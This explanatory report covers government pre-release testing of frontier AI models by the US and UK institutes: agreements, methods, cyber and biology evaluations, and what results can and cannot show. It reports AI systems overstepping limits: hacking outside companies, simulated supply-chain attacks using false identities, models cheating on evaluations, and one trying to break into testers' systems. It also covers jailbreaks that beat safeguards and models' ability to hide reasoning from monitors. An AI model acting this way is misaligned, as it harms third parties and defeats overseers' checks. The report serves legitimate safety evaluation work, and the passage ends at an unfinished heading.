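# Government testing of AI models before release: who supports it and what that support shows

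## What government pre-deployment testing is and who does it

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office in the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It tests AI models, some of them before public release. A developer such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind gives CAISI access to a new model, and government evaluators assess how much it could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers often reduce or remove the model's safeguards for these tests. Safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters on input and output, stop a model from giving harmful help, so testers can better see what the model can do without them. When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the arrangement on 5 May 2026, NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier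 AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models.

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it outside the company. Several kinds of organisation do this, but here the term means testing by a government body unless another tester is named. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Their best-known tests are dangerous capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can do something harmful.

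The word "deployment" is slightly misleading here, because a developer may use a model inside the company, to write code or run experiments, well before it sells access to anyone. This is called internal deployment, and it means a model can be tested before release but after it has been in use for some time.

### Other kinds of testing, and licensing

Developers test their own models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the usual method, in which researchers give a system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. If the system looks very capable at hacking or biology, the developer may make it decline certain tasks for the general public. Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told NPR that evaluations can inform a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before the company decides whether to release the model.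 A government test adds an outside check, and can also add expertise and facilities that the company may lack. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government can take part.

Private firms also offer outside testing. One of them, Irregular, runs cybersecurity evaluations for Meta. Pardesi and Dey (2026) reported in *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access during a test, and that the model then hacked another company. NPR found that private evaluators face an imbalance of power and potential conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. In November 2026, the Associated Press noted in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the large developers can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

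Government institutes are publicly funded, so developers are not their customers, which removes one source of pressure. But the British and American institutes both test by agreement with developers, and a developer that has not signed an agreement has no obligation to give them access. The boundary between public and private testing has also become less clear. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord in which they promised, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights and technology nonprofit Upturn, asked the Associated Press what role would remain for government testing if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems or hired outside evaluators.

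Under a licensing system, a seller may not sell a product without permission. Neither institute began with the power to grant or refuse it. When the British government announced its institute in 2023, it said that the evaluations would not designate any system as "safe" and that the institute would hold no responsibility for release decisions, according to Pinsent Masons in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. CAISI's agreements are also voluntary. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that the centre lacked permanent legal standing and that draft bills to provide it had not passed, though the Trump administration was then considering a mandatory review by executive order. CAISI can test models somewhat as the federal road safety agency crash-tests cars, but that agency also publishes its results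 and sets national standards.

Both institutes also test models after release. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, a later test may be the only one a government gets to make. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists a CAISI assessment of it. Officials can use such an assessment to judge how far a foreign competitor has come and to warn businesses about security flaws, but no one can then repair the copies that people have already downloaded. Some American models may also miss government testing before release. Pardesi and Dey report that the Trump administration told developers its planned voluntary testing regime would leave out open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron.

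### From Bletchley to two renamed institutes

The practice took its present form at the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement on the risks of frontier AI. The next day a smaller group, which did not include China, agreed that government agencies would test the next generation of models before and after deployment, and that each government would build up its own capacity to do so. The parties were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The developers were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

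Britain turned its four-month-old Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances in AI. The British government expected evaluations to give early warning of some of the most concerning risks, but conceded that they might not find the limits of a model's capabilities or give assurance that safeguards worked. In the United States, President Biden established a body of the same name by executive order in 2023, as Axios noted in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

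Both institutes dropped the word "safety" in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February, keeping its initials, and the American one became CAISI in June. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* reproduces the announcement in which the Commerce Department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. The new centre was to evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping commercial systems secure.

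CAISI's testing appears to have changed less than its aims. Axios had expected a turn from safety to acceleration, but found that the centre continued testing. Tom's Hardware judged that its core function, evaluating frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, had remained largely the same. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for CAISI: the adoption of AI across the US economy, an international environment that favours American AI, the tracking of competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI, and its protection from adversaries. None of these mentions safety, although CAISI began as a safety institute. Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack still fits under secure deployment.

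The American centre changed its name a second time after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though its agreements with developers bear the older name. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that the new term could cause confusion, because scientists use it for AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive task. The centre's current description commits it to working on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and also to assessing rival countries' systems, opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and securing US dominance of international standards.

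The list of demonstrable risks does not mention AI systems escaping human control, but the centre has addressed that risk elsewhere. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that the centre wrote in 2026 with two federal security agencies. They deal with AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and with what a developer should do when an agent acts without instruction in ways that undermine its operator's controls.

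A very small organisation does all this work. According to the Associated Press, the American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The director appointed in April 2026 lost the job within days, his successor resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was also serving as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will politicise the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

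### Who has agreed to what

Five developers are known to have testing agreements with CAISI, the American centre. Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs in August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and a spokesperson told Axios that they continued under updated memoranda of understanding. The agreements cover evaluation before and after release, as well as joint research.

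Meta was not included in the May announcement, although Tom's Hardware took it to mean that every major American frontier developer now took part. In June 2026 *ABD’den Meta’ya denetim baskısı*, a Turkish report in Sabah drawing on Reuters, described Meta as the only large company without an agreement to share its models voluntarily with the federal government. The White House was pressing Meta to join, and Hale (2026) quotes the company's reply in its title, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. Meta had signed the Bletchley agreement two and a half years earlier, which shows that a company can make a promise in principle without signing a working arrangement. The administration finalised a broader voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published the text as of September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*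 (2026).

The British arrangements are voluntary too, and the government says less about them. In October 2025 a member of Parliament asked for an assessment of how mandatory pre-deployment testing would affect the risk to the public. The minister replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025) that AISI evaluates models before and after deployment in voluntary collaboration with leading developers, and that it had tested over 30 models since November 2023. The reply did not name the developers or include the requested assessment.

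That figure and CAISI's "more than 40" are the latest public totals, but they measure different things. The British government counted models, while CAISI counted evaluations, and one model can undergo several. Neither total separates tests before release from tests after it. CAISI's total includes both, and it is not clear how many of those evaluations came early enough for a developer to act on them before launch. A better count may take a while, since Congress was asking by August 2026 why CAISI had stopped making its reports public, and the Associated Press found in November that it still had not resumed.

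### Three groups that endorse the practice

People who want very different things from AI policy tend to favour government testing before release. Three groups matter most here.

*Pause advocates* want governments to halt the development of more capable models, by law or treaty, until someone can show that such models are safe. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence, with penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Team Human is close to this group but asks for less than a halt. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down.

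*Conditional-scaling advocates* accept further development as long as safeguards keep up with measured capabilities. This approach, often called responsible scaling, depends on measurement because nobody can tell which safeguards a model needs without knowing, for example, how good it is at hacking.

*National-lead advocates* think safety depends on the United States or its allies staying ahead of rivals, above all China. The Trump administration is the most powerful example. Axios called the administration's May 2026 testing agreements a sharp change from an approach that had put rapid innovation without guardrails first in order to beat China.

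One person can belong to more than one of these groups. Someone can, without contradiction, want America ahead of China and also want each release to wait for adequate safeguards. Pardesi and Dey mention prominent AI leaders who would slow development until safeguards are stronger, a position that combines elements of the pause and conditional scaling.

Groups with opposed aims may agree on testing because it works and they can all see that it does. They may also share a view of the danger and differ only over the remedy. Or endorsing testing may commit them to very little, since the tests are voluntary, the institutes are small and a developer can still release a model after a worrying result. Only the last explanation implies that support should shrink once a test could hold up a release.

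## How an institute tests an unreleased model

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September 2026, and enough is public about that test to follow most of the process. Much of this information appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the document that a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its abilities, risks and safeguards. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) gives the fullest account of the general procedure. CAISI has described its methods in much less detail, and they may differ from AISI's.

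### Agreeing on the terms

Testing is voluntary, so it begins when a developer offers access to a model. The institute then decides whether the model is worth testing. In its first year, AISI focused on models likely to match or beat the best then available, which it judged roughly by the amount of computation used to train them. It acknowledged that this approach could miss models that were risky for other reasons.

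The developer and the institute then have to agree on which version to test. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and each can behave differently from the one before. When AISI tested two checkpoints of the same Anthropic model in the spring of 2026, the later one completed a simulated attack twice as often. Testers want to start early, but an early checkpoint may not closely resemble the released model. In 2024 AISI was considering whether to do most of its testing on an early "proxy" version, and it left open how similar the proxy would have to be.

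They also have to agree on how long the testers get. AISI sorts its tests into three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. If the results are worrying, testers spend another week or two trying harder to draw out the model's abilities and examining particular successes and failures. After a large jump in capability, AISI wants several weeks, with full teams of subject experts and perhaps a study of how much the model helps human volunteers.

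AISI presented these tiers as an ideal, and evaluators can get much less time in practice. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. OpenAI did not say how many days AISI had, but it reported that limited time reduced the depth of the institute's analysis. AISI could not complete its tests of how well a monitor would catch Astra misbehaving as an agent.

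Security arrangements have to protect both the developer and the testers. The developer is lending a valuable product that its competitors have not seen. The testers hold dangerous material, including ways to misuse a model and remove its safeguards, and their work can produce a version more dangerous than the one they received. AISI restricts each test to a named list of staff. It gives each major developer and each pre-release test its own code name, so that people outside the team cannot tell from a message which model has arrived. It also wants guarantees that the developer will not record what testers type, because a developer that kept the questions could learn what the next test will contain.

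Outsiders see very little of this stage. When CAISI announced its newest agreements in May 2026, for example, it did not say how long its testers had spent on any unreleased model.

### What each form of access lets testers learn

Testers can use a model through the same interface as a paying customer. This shows them what the public will get, including how often the model refuses dangerous requests, but it cannot show them what information the model could provide if it did not refuse.

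OpenAI's own biology tests of Astra show how much refusals can hide about a model's ability. One has 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how that people usually learn only by doing the work. Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as its expert benchmark. But it had refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. The result therefore doesn't show whether Astra would have scored above the benchmark if it had answered every question.

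AISI asks developers for the version they intend to release and a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without the usual training to refuse harmful ones. It also asks for the ability to switch external filters on and off. Testers can then compare what harm the model could do with how well its safeguards prevent it. If the helpful-only version can do something harmful and the release version refuses, public safety depends on how well the refusals and filters hold up. CAISI says that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they don't always. It has not said which developers have declined to supply them, or when.

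Cyber tests need filters turned off for the same reason. When AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, it disabled the classifiers, separate programs that watch for dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI says the institute also gave the model a live internet connection so that it could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the institute normally uses deliberately permissive conditions like these, and that in one such test agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

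Some testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it on additional examples from a subject, such as questions and answers in chemistry, to see whether its performance improves. They do this because a determined user might do the same. A model that seems weak at a task may need only a little extra training to become good at it, and testers who can only type questions would not discover this.

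Access to a model's reasoning also helps testers. Models such as Astra write out a chain of thought before they answer, and customers usually see at most a summary of it. AISI could read Astra's raw chain of thought, so it learned that the model often considered whether an action was within the rules before breaking them. AISI had planned to rely on summaries for monitoring during its cyber tests, but up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated attacks. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning but not GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with an older model instead.

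A government can test in a classified setting, which most private evaluators cannot. Testers there can use secret information about what hostile states or terrorist groups are trying to do and where they get stuck. AISI notes that explaining in detail how a model could lead to harm often requires such information. The public does not learn which of CAISI's tests took place in classified settings or what the results were.

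For American tests, some of this specialist knowledge comes through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. CAISI convenes this group of AI and national security experts from different federal agencies. Evaluators from other agencies who take part in CAISI's tests regularly give feedback through it. An office of CAISI's size could hardly employ specialists in every kind of weapon, so it makes sense to borrow them. When CAISI described the taskforce in May 2026, it did not list the member agencies, explain how it uses their advice, or say that the taskforce has any authority over a release.

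### Choosing threats and preparing the tests

A general model can do so many things that testers have to decide what to look for. AISI's 2024 list included help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, manipulation of people's beliefs, and autonomous action that might limit human oversight. It also included the strength of a model's safeguards. AISI chose these partly for the scale of the possible harm and partly because a government has expertise in some of them that others lack.

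For each threat, testers work out the steps that could lead from the model to the harm. If the worry is that a person with no training could carry out an attack, the test should imitate a novice's questions, which AISI suggests taking from recorded conversations between real novices and AI systems. If the worry is a well-funded group, testers should put much more effort into getting expert performance out of the model. They also need to test every step. AISI found that a model's performance could vary greatly from one kind of cyber task to another, so a low score on one is weak evidence that the model would do badly on the rest.

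When an ability is too dangerous to test directly, testers use a harmless stand-in, such as an ordinary laboratory problem that demands similar skills. They need evidence that success at the stand-in indicates success at the dangerous task.

AISI does most of this work before the model arrives. It writes down its tasks, scoring rules, comparison groups and the general form of its conclusions, and has its research directors and outside advisers review them. It also drafts the report, leaving the results blank. This preparation resembles the preregistration of a medical trial. It saves time when a launch is close and makes it harder for testers to change their standard of success after they have seen the results.

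The rest of the preparation is elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. It depends on the model, so testers cannot do much of it in advance. They try different instructions and settings, and they give the model tools and a scaffold, which is software that lets it take repeated steps, handle files and recover from errors. If testers tune their instructions on the same tasks they later score, the model will look more capable than it is, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

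AISI has published this general method and Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests. It does not publish everything, and does not want to reveal its full methodology to the developers.

### Question sets and agent tasks

The easiest tests to run are sets of questions. A model can answer hundreds in a short time, and multiple-choice answers are easy to mark. AISI gets more information from open questions, where the model has to explain a procedure or find the fault in one. Experts write a marking guide for each question, a second AI model marks the answers, and the institute compares that model's marks with those of human experts. Good answers still do not show that anyone could use them, and AISI advises against making strong claims from automated tests alone.

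Agent tasks require the model to do something. Cyber tests usually take the form of "capture the flag" exercises, which security professionals also use for training. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer, and the model has to find a weakness and use it to retrieve the text. Scoring is simple because the model either retrieves the flag or does not. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes an AISI suite of 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. No model could complete tasks at this level before April 2025.

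AISI also uses these tasks to measure how fast models are improving. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and has timed real experts on over a third of them. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had then risen well above the trend. Both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so the suite could no longer measure their full ability.

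### Simulated networks

A real attack on a company involves many steps, and a failure at any of them can end it. To test whether a model can carry out such an attack, AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control of it. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

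Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step simulated attack. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. It failed to finish "Cooling Tower", a harder simulation involving industrial equipment. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and AISI later described this work as pre-deployment testing.

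AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which by May had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. In the same report, GPT-5.5 scored 3 out of 10 on The Last Ones, up from the 2 that Digital Watch had reported. With only ten attempts, some of the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. But no model had finished Cooling Tower before, so the newer checkpoint was probably better. AISI did not say whether anyone outside Anthropic was already using the checkpoint when AISI tested it. Neither network had active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI drew conclusions only about small, weakly defended systems.

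### Comparisons with people

Biology tests cannot go as far as producing a weapon, so testers compare the model's abilities with those of people. The most informative design is a human uplift study, in which some participants do a task with an AI model and others use existing tools such as internet search. The difference between the groups shows how much the model helps. The task must be harmless but similar enough to the dangerous one for the results to be useful. These studies take a long time, and AISI does not consider them practical for every threat. It uses them to learn what level of ability should cause concern, then uses cheaper automated tests to track whether models reach that level.

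A quicker method is to give experts and the model the same questions and compare their scores. AISI published no biology results in its 2024 account, but OpenAI's tests of Astra illustrate the method. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, supplied 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. The 36 virologists who tried such questions averaged 22%, and Astra scored 56%. On another set, about errors in published laboratory procedures, Astra scored 41%, below the 54% that OpenAI treats as a strong expert's score. Outscoring experts is impressive because these questions are hard even for specialists, but it doesn't by itself show that the model could help a novice succeed in a laboratory.

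Expert red teaming is less formal. Specialists spend time with the model and try to get it to help with something harmful. They may work through the known steps of a particular crime, or start with a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. Unlike an automated test, experts can follow up on an odd answer. But their time is expensive, and they usually try each scenario only once.

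### Attempts to defeat safeguards

Testers who red team a model's safeguards assume that the model could do harm and check whether someone could get past its protections. They look above all for a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that works for many forbidden requests with little change.

AISI's testers took about six hours of red teaming to find a method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious request they had prepared, according to Digital Today, a South Korean technology outlet. The testers were skilled professionals, and an ordinary user might need far longer, but the result shows that the safeguards could fail completely once someone had found the right method.

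A good safeguard also has to allow harmless requests, or the developer will be under pressure to weaken it. In SecureBio's tests, the version of Astra with safeguards refused 83% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Four private companies also tried to jailbreak Astra and found nothing serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI had given them more information than a customer would have, including which layer of protection had blocked each attempt.

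### What Astra did without being asked

The tests described so far measure what a model can do for a person who wants to cause harm. AISI also tests what a model does on its own initiative. It built a new test for Astra because models had recently attacked real open-source software projects. These were supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people build into their own products.

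The test was a simulation in which other AI models generated the responses to everything Astra did, and Astra could not reach any actual network. It had to solve a difficult cybersecurity challenge after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. Its methods included using false identities and making useful contributions to a project to earn the developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500.

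AISI published its own report on 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch. AISI found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

This shows what an outside tester can add, because OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. In one of them, a model could cheat on a hard task by breaking into a separate server that OpenAI had planted as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in about 60% of cases and Astra never did. OpenAI described Astra as the better aligned of the two, meaning its behaviour is closer to what OpenAI intends. Both results can be true, since a model may learn to leave one kind of target alone and still attack another. But someone who saw only OpenAI's test would have had the wrong idea of how Astra behaves in AISI's scenario.

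Astra often identified its surroundings as possibly simulated, and sometimes it correctly spotted the mistakes that gave the simulation away. The result would be much less alarming if Astra attacked only when it had correctly identified everything as simulated. AISI was running further experiments on this when the system card came out. It pointed out that models from other developers had wrongly labelled parts of their surroundings as simulated before they acted against real systems, so a model's classification of its surroundings as simulated provides limited reassurance.

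Before release, AISI also gave Astra research work at a simulated AI company and found no case in which it sabotaged safety research. AISI then examined whether people could rely on Astra's written reasoning to oversee it. Without writing anything down, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It followed instructions about what its reasoning should contain in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both abilities could help a model hide what it is doing, but AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

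### Who receives the results

The developer normally hears the results first. AISI aims to report them before release, and its feedback can include specific attacks that the safeguards failed to stop. The developer may not hear everything, though. In 2024 AISI was still working out how to tell a company about findings that touched on national security.

Governments use the results to inform officials and advise organisations. CAISI's agreements are meant to help officials understand what models can do and how American developers compare with foreign ones. In Britain, AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. When AISI published its results for Mythos Preview, it told organisations to install security updates promptly, control access to their systems and keep thorough logs.

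What the institutes publish varies a good deal. In late 2024 the British and American institutes tested two models together before release, under an agreement they had signed that April. AISI published a report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and one on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. The two institutes still work together. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at cyber tasks.

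Other results appear only as a few paragraphs in a developer's system card, and many are not published at all. AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, but its blog reports pre-release tests of only a handful of named models. In October 2026 it published work on biological AI tools, on the security of its own testing and on why a model had misbehaved during one of its tests, but no report on a new unreleased model. CAISI has published less and has not named the unreleased models among its more than 40 evaluations, so outsiders cannot compare its findings with how those models behaved after launch.

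## What a test result can and cannot establish

Even if both institutes published everything, readers would still have to work out what each result meant. Claude Mythos Preview took complete control of AISI's simulated company network, which showed that it could do so. It did not finish the simulation with industrial equipment, but that showed only that it failed with the tools and token budget it was using.

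In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, argue that tests can put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A model that succeeds at a task can do at least that much, but one that fails might succeed if someone with better tools tried.

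The difference matters most for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart say these arguments often assume that if a model fails to do something in testing, it probably can't do it in the world, and that milder abilities will appear before dangerous ones and give warning. They think current methods can't support either assumption well enough to rely on it.

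### What a success proves

Evaluators need to check even a successful result, because the model may have cheated. AISI's hacking tasks limit which computers and methods a model may use, and AISI counts any step outside those limits as cheating. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked tried to cheat at least sometimes. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that were not part of the task. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

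A model that cheats on a task hasn't shown the skill the task was meant to measure. Asking the models is little help, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff therefore read transcripts before publishing a score, and they believe that no undetected cheating has inflated their published results. But AISI says that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that also tests frontier models.

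Testers can still learn something about a model when it cheats. AISI once gave a model a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The test was useless as a measure of hacking skill, but it showed how far that model would go to finish a task.

An honest success on a test also has to carry over to the real world. If a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, testers can expect about 60% on similar questions, but real attackers don't draw their problems from that set. Barnett and Thiergart stress that a model may do better outside the test, where people can try approaches that the testers never considered. It may also do worse, because a real company may have staff watching for intruders, while AISI's simulated networks had none. The lower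 bound is therefore firm for the task that the model completed, but applying it to a real attack requires further evidence.

### Why a failure proves less

Barnett and Thiergart's main example of a misleading failure comes from tests that Meta released in 2024. Some of them required a model to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets input overwrite data stored next to the memory reserved for it. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of these flaws, but with better tools it exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

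The better tools came from Glazunov and Brand (2024) at Project Zero, Google's security research team, who thought Meta had made the tests unrealistically hard. Meta gave the model a whole program and asked for a single answer, with no room to reason or try anything out. A human researcher would make a guess, run the program, look at what happened and guess again. Glazunov and Brand let the model work in roughly this way, with tools for reading code, doing calculations and watching the program run.

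The original figures are average scores that include partial credit, so they aren't exactly percentages of flaws exploited. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 in Meta's paper, 0.71 on one attempt with the new tools, and 1.00 when Glazunov and Brand allowed ten attempts. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, scored 0.26 over twenty attempts with the new tools, and as much as 0.72 when Glazunov and Brand added just one sentence telling it to find a flaw and exploit it.

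Meta's researchers had concluded from the low scores that existing language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. They badly underestimated what GPT-4 Turbo could do on these exercises, but they may have been right about its practical importance. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that such tools needed substantial progress before they would matter to a professional's daily work. But later the same year, Google Project Zero (2024) announced that a successor to their system had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program.

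Testers have become better at elicitation since then, but the number of tokens they allow a model still affects the result. AISI found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. It also found that models solved about 8% of its own cyber tasks only when given more tokens. An attacker would need money to run a model with a higher limit, but no special skill.

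Giving a model more computation during a test doesn't always improve its results. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* notes that on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. Such a plateau is some evidence that the testers have found the limit of what more computation can do. It doesn't rule out a jump in performance from better tools or from material that a user supplies during the conversation. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails each part of a dangerous task might learn the missing parts from such material.

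### Bad luck and bad elicitation

Testers also have to allow for luck, since a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next under identical conditions. Suppose that a model fails a simulated attack ten times out of ten. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)^10. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

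*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A model that fails ten test runs in a row could still succeed about a quarter of the time. For example, a model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten runs about 11% of the time. This would matter to a company under attack, because an attacker can keep trying. In twenty attempts on a real target of the same difficulty, that model would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

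A success rate from ten runs is just as uncertain. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. The newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10, which gives an interval of about 26% to 88%. If both versions had the same true success rate, a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time.

More runs reduce this uncertainty. With no success in 100 runs, the upper limit falls to about 3%, and with 30 successes in 100, the interval narrows to between 21% and 40%. Astra made 60 unrequested attacks in 499 runs, which puts its rate in that scenario between roughly 9% and 15%.

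All of these intervals describe a single set-up, meaning one combination of tools, instructions and budget. With enough runs, testers can measure the model's success rate with that set-up as precisely as they want. But the danger from misuse depends on the highest success rate an attacker could reach with any available set-up, and testers can't learn that by repeating the same one.

Project Zero's results show how large the difference can be. Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's original prompt twenty times and credited the model with its best answer to each problem. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose only from 0.02 to 0.20. All the solutions were partial, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at about 0.50 however many times they repeated the prompt. With the new tools, the model scored 0.71 in a single attempt. A thousand runs of the original prompt would have measured the model's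 performance with that prompt very precisely without showing what it could do with better tools.

The choice of tasks is another source of error. AISI estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete, and it acknowledges that its longest estimates depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more. It has timed few human experts on those six, and models might have done better or worse on other long tasks.

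### Future models and unexpected threats

Developers also use tests to decide whether they can safely train a more capable model. They look for precursors, which are milder abilities that should appear before a dangerous one. If a model lacks the precursor, the developer assumes that training can safely continue until the next round of tests. Some developers call the expected gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability a safety buffer.

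Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently show that a gap exists between the precursor and the dangerous ability, or how wide it is. The gap may be narrower than expected, so that a model passes through it between two rounds of testing. Or a single improvement in training may produce both abilities together, without warning. Developers don't have the long record of accurate forecasts that could give them confidence.

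AISI's measurements show that forecasting is useful but can fail. The length of cyber task that models could complete doubled at a steady rate, so officials could predict roughly what to prepare for, until Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend. An official who had used the trend to estimate when a certain ability would arrive would have expected it later than it came. AISI tries to reduce such surprises by giving partial credit and dividing hard tasks into steps, which can show that a model is getting closer before it succeeds.

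Testers also have to think of a threat before they can test for it. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genomic data might notice a biological danger that human experts had missed. The tasks that are difficult for AI models may not be the ones that are difficult for people, so human experience is an uncertain guide to which dangers a model poses. AISI built its supply-chain test for Astra only after other models had attacked real software projects. Once testers know about a danger, they can check every later model for it, but it may first appear outside the laboratory.

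### Models that act on their own

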